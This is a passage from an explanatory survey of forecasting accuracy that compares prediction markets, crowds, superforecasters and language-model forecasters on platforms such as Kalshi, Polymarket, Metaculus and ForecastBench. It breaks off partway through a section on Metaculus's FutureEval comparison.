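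These markets were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points, which removed many of those with prices near 0% or 100%. A second experiment used 110 Manifold markets that traded in a currency worth about a dollar a unit. The bets moved the price by four points and cost $15.72 on average. The gap again shrank but remained six days later. It is unknown whether the result holds on an exchange where such a push costs many thousands of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that the effect would last longer there because undoing it would cost more, but a larger error also offers more profit to whoever corrects it.

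An older field experiment, published by the economist Colin Camerer in 1998, had a different result. He placed bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races finish quickly, and regular bettors probably agree fairly well about what the odds should be. Questions about advanced AI take years to resolve and people disagree widely about them, so they are more like the Manifold markets. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025 because these are less typical of other platforms, but they noted that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

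### When people see each other's answers

Forecasters in a crowd influence each other even when they don't trade. Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011). Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of the answers and some saw nothing. Information about others' answers narrowed the spread of estimates without a matching gain in the crowd's accuracy. It also made the students more confident.

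The crowd-error identity shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, three people guessed that a company would release 6, 9 and 15 models, and the true number was 8. Suppose each of them hears that the mean guess is 10 and moves their own guess halfway towards it.

| | Guesses | Mean | Average squared error | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6, 9, 15 | 10 | 18 | 4 |
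| After | 8, 9.5, 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 4 |

The three forecasters' individual guesses are now more accurate on average, but the crowd's combined estimate is no better. The guesses run from 8 to 12.5 instead of from 6 to 15, so the true answer, which was well inside the range, is now at its edge. Someone who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the second set of guesses more, without good reason.

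The result depends on who changes their mind. If only the third person moves halfway, from 15 to 12.5, the mean drops to 9.2 and the crowd's squared error falls from 4 to about 1.4. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a similar effect among 1,360 people recruited online. When everyone had equal influence, the mean became more accurate because the people whose guesses were furthest out tended to revise most. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether it was good or bad.

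Discussion can also make crowds more accurate. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions. People answered alone, then debated in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

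These experiments mostly used questions whose answers somebody could look up. On such questions, the person who knows more can often say so and be believed. In an argument about the effects of advanced AI, it is less clear who should hold firm, and the most confident or famous member of a panel may end up at the centre of the network. An organiser can guard against this by recording everyone's forecast before and after the discussion. If the spread of forecasts has shrunk but nobody can name a fact or argument that caused it, the agreement adds little evidence.

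### When models see each other's answers

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 resolved yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three. Each model made a forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and made another. The group's answer was the median.

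Each group contained either the three different models or three copies of one model. Its members received either the same background information or a different piece each. The scores below are logarithmic, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
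| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

When different models read each other's forecasts, their score improved by about 4%, but copies of the same model did not improve. This is weak evidence because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not be if Schneider and Schramm had corrected for running four tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.0125. The experiment also could not show whether models pool scattered information, because the extra information did not improve their forecasts even when one model had all of it, whereas the clues in the laboratory markets were certain to matter.

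Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model gain nothing because they share the same biases, but they did not measure this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

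So buying forecasts from three companies gives a user less protection than it seems to, and the protection may shrink as models improve. The 60% measures agreement on wrong exam answers, so it can't go straight into the formula for the value of correlated forecasters, which uses the correlation between errors in probabilities. A user with a few hundred resolved questions can calculate that correlation by subtracting the outcome from each model's forecast and correlating the differences. She can do the same with forecasts from people or markets before choosing which to add.

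### Probabilities that don't fit together

The accuracy experiments described so far all needed a known answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that works before anyone knows the outcome. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an American presidential election, at least one of those probabilities is too high, whoever wins. A trader could sell the forecaster a contract on each party for 60 cents, with each contract paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

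They wrote ten such checks and applied them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Another model generated the related questions, and each tested model answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to match another. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of that time, failed four of the checks on questions from forecasting sites.

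| Check | What should hold | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% |
| Condition | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 41% |

Newer models may do better, but the failure rates are a reason not to read much into the second digit of a model's forecast. A failed check also gives a minimum for the error. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 120%, the two errors total at least 20 points, so at least one of the answers is off by 10 points or more. Errors of any size are still possible when the probabilities add up to 100%.

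Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. Across the models, the size of a model's violations on the condition check correlated with its Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. The negation check tracked accuracy much less well than the condition check, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models were if anything less accurate. Few models took part, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks.

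Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the nearest set of probabilities that fitted together, and reported the adjusted answer. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program corrected for, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The adjustment can only compromise between two answers, because it has no information about which was closer to the truth.

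A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass many of the checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation and rewording checks, and by their formulas it passes seven of the ten. It fails the condition check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason why that check was a better guide to accuracy. Developers who train models to pass the checks could produce models that also pass without forecasting well, but in ways that are harder to spot.

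The method is still useful for distant events because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. A user can write her own checks in a few minutes. For example, she can ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 and by 2045, in separate sessions, and then for the chance that there is none by each date. If the 2035 figure for a catastrophe is higher than the 2045 figure, she shouldn't rely on either.

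### Steady answers can be wrong

An aggregator that never changed its answer would be unaffected by manipulators and misleading neighbours, but also by real evidence. Resistance to meaningless changes is valuable only if the aggregator also responds to real evidence, so a user needs to test both. With a language model, she can reword the question ten times and note how far the answer moves, then add a piece of real news and see whether it moves further. Suppose rewording alone produces answers anywhere from 1% to 4%, and the news raises the answer from 2% to 3%. She can't tell from one run whether the news had any effect, so she would have to ask the question many times with and without it and compare the averages.

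Even an aggregator that passes both tests may have started from the wrong base rate. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, one starting from a base rate of 1% and the other from 10%. Both then learn something that is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and both update correctly, to about 5% and 36%. Each forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another and stay the same however the question is worded, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of seven. Changing the inputs will not show which forecaster is closer to the truth.

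## The live record of markets, crowds and superforecasters

Only outcomes can show which forecaster started from the right base rate. Markets, polls and superforecasters have made public forecasts on hundreds of thousands of questions before anybody knew the answers, so hindsight can't have improved their scores the way it can in backtesting. But most of these questions were about events days or weeks away, and researchers have scored very few forecasts made more than three years ahead.

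### Market prices and outcomes

Most of the recent evidence on markets comes from Kalshi, an exchange that has had a US federal licence since 2020, and Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange where people can trade under pseudonyms. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before each market closed and any available daily prices from the ten days before that. Events with higher prices generally happened more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached.

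Cheap contracts, however, won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern, also seen at racetracks, the favourite-longshot bias. Large losses can come from small errors in probability. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% on average, although its price is only two percentage points too high. Still, someone who reads that price as the risk of a disaster will overestimate the risk by two-thirds. Kalshi contracts in this period also traded in whole cents from 1 to 99, so no price could represent a risk of one in a thousand.

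The estimated size of the bias depends on how the trades are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, though the confidence interval included zero. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, and gained 4.1% when every event did. One event, such as a presidential election, can contain dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, and long shots did worst in events with many contracts. A 3-cent price is therefore more likely to be too high if the contract belongs to such an event. The bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sports. In technology, the category closest to AI, it depended on the weighting.

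### When 70 cents does not mean 70%

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimates how far prices need correcting, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on both exchanges. Its correction is the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project applied to its polls, plus a term for any general lean towards "yes" or "no". The formula's exponent, b, is above 1 if prices are too close to 50%. Le estimated b for six subjects and nine periods before closing. The table applies some of the Kalshi estimates to prices of 70 and 10 cents, without the extra term.

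| Subject | 70 cents, 12–24 hours before closing | 70 cents, over a month before | 10 cents, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% | 2% |
| Sports | 71% | 81% | 2% |
| Crypto | 70% | 76% | 5% |
| Finance | 70% | 73% | 7% |
| Weather | 68% | 76% | 5% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 69% | 11% |

Most market prices can be read as probabilities a day before closing, but more than a month before closing, prices in every subject except entertainment were too close to 50%.

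The figures for politics are less secure than the number of trades suggests. Le fitted the formula to trades, so heavily traded events count most, and Kalshi had only 6,609 political contracts, many of which depended on the same elections. The pattern also appears on Polymarket, but its traders were also betting on the 2024 US presidential election, so this confirmation is only partly independent. Bürgi and colleagues weighted contracts equally and found less bias in politics than in most other subjects. After accounting for contracts that belong to the same event, Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, periods and trade sizes is noise.

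Other errors are specific to certain contracts. In the last hour before closing, Kalshi's weather prices were too far from 50%, so a contract priced at 70 cents had about a 64% chance of paying out. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports markets and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not near its end. Parlays, which pay only if several separate bets all win, cost more than the product of the individual prices, and the excess grew with the number of bets. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no", a bias that is relevant to contracts on whether something dramatic will happen.

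### Thin trading and tied-up money

Kalshi's website shows the last traded price as a percentage. On 7 May 2025, its market on whether US inflation for April would exceed 0.3% showed 28%, but anyone who wanted to buy "yes" had to pay 32 cents, and only $33.60 worth was on offer at that price. The market's probability could reasonably have been anything from 28% to 32%. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts that attracted under $1,000, and half of the contracts they studied still attracted less than $9,000 in total, counting both sides.

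More trading doesn't remove the long-shot bias. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by trading volume. The bias was largest in the least traded group, but about as large in the busiest group as in the middle one.

Prices for the same outcome can differ even between busy markets. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine platforms that took bets on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. Polymarket alone handled $3.6 billion in bets related to the election, yet prices differed between platforms by 6.2 percentage points on average. Part of this gap is artificial, because six of the platforms were bookmakers, which included a profit margin in their odds and seldom updated them. But traders also couldn't easily exploit the differences, because Americans could not legally use the British exchange Betfair, for example, and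 money on one platform couldn't back a bet on another. Checking several exchanges is therefore worthwhile before quoting a price as the market's.

That election is only weak evidence for prediction markets, though it is often cited as a triumph for them. Their contracts traded near 62 cents on election night. If one source gives an event a 62% chance and another gives it 50%, and the event happens, the odds in favour of the first source rise by a factor of only 1.24.

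Long-dated contracts have a further problem, because traders who bet against an overpriced long shot give up the interest they could earn elsewhere until the question resolves. This fits a 2013 finding by the economists Lionel Page and Robert Clemen that long shots on InTrade, an older exchange, were overpriced well before closing but not near it. It also fits Le's results, in which the average b fell from 1.32 more than a month before closing to 0.99 in the last hour.

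The interest traders forgo on money tied up in bets can't fully explain why long shots are overpriced. At 4% a year, that interest comes to about 0.1% over ten days, yet Kalshi's long shots were overpriced throughout their last ten days. On Polymarket, long-shot losses were no smaller in events where traders needed less cash to bet against several outcomes at once. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce Kalshi's prices by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

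### The Good Judgment Project

The main evidence on prediction polls and superforecasters is now over a decade old. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the US intelligence research agency IARPA had five teams answer hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. According to Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions typically asked about events between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which reasonable forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, so the results provide little evidence about rare events.

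The project recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its Brier score was 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. Ben from the earlier example, who was right on 80% of the questions where he was 80% sure, would have finished around the middle of the volunteers. The best volunteers scored about as well as someone who is always 93% sure and is right 93% of the time.

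About 70% of the superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so their success was not mainly luck. They were also more accurate 300 days before an outcome than regular forecasters were 100 days before, which is good evidence of skill at forecasting most of a year ahead.

The project also compared markets with polls in a two-season experiment, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to one or the other, forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions.

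This experiment could not separate the effect of trading from the effect of how the project combined the answers, so in a later season the project required 535 traders to state a probability before every order. On 113 questions, their market prices scored 0.227 on Brier's doubled scale. The plain mean of their stated probabilities did worse, at 0.283, but the weighted and extremized version did better, at 0.210. The difference between 0.227 and 0.210 could be due to chance, and is roughly that between giving the correct answer 66% and 68%. Averaging the prices with the stated probabilities was significantly better than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that their trades had not fully conveyed.

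### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they outperformed professional analysts with access to secret information. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted communications. His source was an unnamed participant in the project.

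People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts forecast by trading on an internal market, and the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than that market. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the project's successor company, Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They don't know what data he had seen.

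The winning method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecast was a plain market price, so the study also didn't directly compare superforecasters with analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, but the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written by two of the reviewers and published by the Washington think tank IFP, put the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Goldstein and his colleagues had also chosen the winning method after seeing the scores, although several others came within 2% of it.

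Good Judgment replies with an indirect comparison. In the following season, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. But this comparison combines results from two sets of questions, and the lack of a significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good.

The accuracy of the analysts' market is unclear. An earlier study found it more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but most of the reports contained no probabilities, so five analysts read them and inferred some. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) disputes the finding. According to Arb's review, those of the five whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate probabilities, with a correlation of 0.98. The test may therefore have measured the five analysts' forecasting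 skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

It is still remarkable that volunteers with no access to secrets, whose forecasts were combined by a good formula, beat a prediction market of analysts who had that access. But much of the advantage probably came from the formula, and nobody knows how the analysts would have done if their forecasts had been combined the same way.

Other comparisons with experts also show small differences. IFP describes a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. People with secret information are sometimes right. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February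 2022.

### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community forecast. By March 2023, the community's mean Brier score was 0.126 over the full time questions were open, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every event either 85% or 15% would score about the same. Metaculus's track record page showed a better score by default, 0.092, because it used the last forecast before each question resolved, when the answer is often nearly obvious. For someone who needs a forecast months ahead, 0.126 is the more relevant figure.

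Hard questions raise everyone's Brier score, so *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plots the community's scores alongside the score a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect, which is the average of p × (1 − p). If the community scores worse than that, its probabilities were off. Otherwise, a poor score only reflects difficult questions.

Scores also varied widely between subjects, which the average does not show. In most of the site's categories the mean score ranged from about 0.04 to 0.45, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The community could be badly wrong even just before a question resolved. Its worst forecast at that point was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

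### How the three compare

| Record | Questions | Time before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (Bürgi and colleagues) | 46,282 contracts on weather, finance, politics and entertainment | Up to 10 days |
| Kalshi and Polymarket (Le) | 429,000 contracts, over half on sports and crypto | Minutes to more than a month |
| Good Judgment Project | Hundreds of questions, mostly on world politics | Usually a month to a year |
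| Metaculus | Well over 1,000 questions on many subjects | Mostly under a year |

Nobody can rank markets, crowds and superforecasters by their published scores. The superforecaster teams' 0.18 is equivalent to 0.09 on the scale Metaculus uses, where Metaculus scored 0.126, but IARPA and Metaculus chose different questions, which could account for the entire difference. A fair comparison requires people or systems to answer the same questions at the same time, which is why the Good Judgment Project's experiments still matter.

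Those experiments suggest that choosing a market or a poll matters less than who takes part and how an organiser combines their answers. A plain average of poll answers is a poor substitute for a market, but giving good forecasters more weight makes a poll at least as accurate. For a question with months to run, the evidence slightly favours a weighted poll. But the project's markets did not use real money, and nobody has repeated the experiment on exchanges as large as Kalshi and Polymarket are now.

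### Forecasts years ahead

Metaculus has one of the few records that extend beyond a year, but one breakdown of its community forecasts shows that the evidence quickly runs out.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

The five-year score is worse than always answering 50%, but eight questions are far too few to conclude anything from. The rows also cover different questions, so the better score at three years than at one doesn't mean that forecasting is easier further ahead. And a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" at any time but usually can't resolve "no" until 2040, so the long-running questions that have already resolved include too many that resolved "yes".

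Old predictions are not much help either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into historical long-range forecasts and found many too vague to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may no longer be available.

The longest properly scored record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports both groups' discrimination as the share of pairs they ranked correctly, the same measure used for the ID-photo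 network. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

These scores are impressive for 25-year forecasts, but the questions may have been easy. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1988 an informed person could have named the most likely candidates. The forecasts also came from individual experts, not from a market or a poll. Discrimination depends only on the order of the probabilities, so doubling every probability, from 1% to 2% and from 10% to 20%, would not have changed the score.

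## The live record of language models as forecasters

Most of the live record of language models as forecasters comes from two public tests. A fair comparison between people and AI systems requires both to answer the same questions at about the same time, and only Metaculus's FutureEval series meets this condition. Its professional forecasters and AI systems answer within a few days of each other. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares current systems with answers that superforecasters gave in July 2024. On both tests, people were clearly ahead in mid-2025, and the best AI systems had roughly caught up by summer 2026.

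### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the number of riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December would exceed the average over the previous year. The other half are market questions, which the Institute copies from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

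Each round of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) draws equally from every source, so a single database of armed conflicts supplies only about a fifth of the dataset questions in a round, even though it makes up about half of the question bank. The rest concern things like share prices, interest rates and sporting records. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, although the ten-year forecasts have no scores yet.

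The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. Language models are very well suited to looking up data and working out base rates, whereas market questions often require judgement about a one-off event. But the two kinds of task overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the Institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain much of the information needed to answer both.

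The human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's forecasts (p < 0.001), and the leading models did about as well as the public.

### The July 2026 parity result

Because today's systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, the Institute adjusts every score for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, it uses all the forecasts to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that this method has a weakness, because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The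 comparison between them depends entirely on other models that answered some of the same questions as each.

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5, then the best model, had 0.101. Linear extrapolation of the models' progress gave an estimated parity date of November 2026. By March 2026 the Institute had moved that estimate to 2027. But that July it announced that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

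The Institute's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy. But a high p-value can also mean that the test had too little data to detect a real difference, so calling a system "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling it equally accurate.

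On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores new entries after about ten days. The Institute sensibly warned that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

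Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, gives the first caveat more weight. It objects that AI systems whose builders keep improving them are being compared with two-year-old forecasts from superforecasters who worked largely alone and had little chance to update. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters worked in teams and revised their forecasts often. The objection is a good one despite Good Judgment's commercial interest, because the July result compares AI systems with the median of separate superforecasters who answered once, which is a lower standard than a team following a question for months.

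A new round with superforecasters would settle much of this, and the Institute promised one for autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

### How much of the score is the market price

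Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive a market price with each market question. The superforecasters also received one, and one forecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The price shown is from the day the Institute drew up the questions, usually ten days before forecasts are due.

By October 2025 Bastani and colleagues had noticed that several models copied the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying was enough to rank it first among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

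In August 2026 the pseudonymous analyst Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to calculate how well copying scores (*The Copier Line*, 2026). The table gives the results on the Brier Index, which the Institute adopted in March. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
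|---|---|---|
| The Institute's own test models, without the shown price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the shown price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone who resubmits the shown price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The market price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from paired runs, in which the Institute gives its own models the same questions twice, once with the price and once without. Across 30 such runs, covering 2,916 pairs of forecasts, the price improved the score in 29, typically by about 16 points. Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. When they were given the price, their changes to it made their forecasts less accurate on the whole than the price alone.

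These test models can't search the news, so the experiment doesn't show that systems like Cassi's would forecast poorly without a market price. Outside entrants have never taken the same paired test. Some of their forecasts are very close to the market, and 67% of one anonymous entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and an independent forecaster would often be close to the price on a question that is nearly settled.

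Dominus's best-known figure needs a correction. The article states that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. But the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent and which the Institute gave to nobody. Against the shown price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better, and Dominus didn't test whether the 69 that did better were merely lucky. It is fair to conclude that most entrants would have done at least as well by resubmitting the shown price, but the results don't rule out that a forecaster could improve on it.

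Two forecasters, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat even the fresher price on a simple test. Of the 527 entries, 90 weren't clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still pass such a test by chance, which is as many as did. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more generous reading because other people had singled them out in July. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the point of comparison from the beginning, though only 57 of their market questions have resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions.

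When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions, the superforecasters' lead over the market hardly changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The mix matters because forecasters in general do best against the market when its price is near 50%, where it has the least information, so the superforecasters might also have led because they had an easier set of questions.

The analysis agrees with the Institute's documents where they overlap. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's scores set the difficulty of market questions and that the shown price is typically ten days old. The market's average Brier score over all questions was 0.0769, and subtracting the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 leaves 0.0596, which converts to the 75.6 on the leaderboard.

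Readers can compare two forecasters' index scores on the same day, but shouldn't compare scores from different months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. It fell because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market, and the formula adds the market's average score back in before converting to the index.

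The index also has a technical fault. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim in March. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points, which rewards exaggerated confidence. The effect should be small when the index summarises hundreds of questions.

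*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint self-published by the forecasting group Vaticinus Research, reaches a more negative conclusion about the models. Using 25 ForecastBench rounds, it estimates that leading models add almost no information to a busy market's price, with no improvement as models grew. Superforecasters added roughly ten times as much in the one round that included them. Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of about 3% from adding models' forecasts to outside ones, but the outside forecasts also included those from crowds and statistical models, which may be easier to improve on than a busy market's.

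Someone who only wants the best available forecast has no reason to mind if an AI system starts from a market price. But the system is then not an independent check on the market. If both give 12%, and the AI got its figure from the market, she has only one source. A good score on ForecastBench's market questions may also overstate how well the system forecasts on questions that no market covers.

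Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did only as well as the market, and wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025, for example, they were at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s. That one success is very weak evidence, because being right at 100% instead of 92% shifts the odds in favor of the more confident forecaster by a factor of only 1.09. The test also covered little more than a dozen decisions, since the Federal Reserve meets just eight times a year.

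### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Metaculus sets questions that resolve within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and opens each to AI systems (bots) for an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answer about a third of these questions. They get three days per question and can discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

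The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer. This matters because picking the ten best on the shared questions would reward luck. For yes/no questions each team's forecast is its median, and when the answer is "yes" the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates the average into a typical case by showing the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

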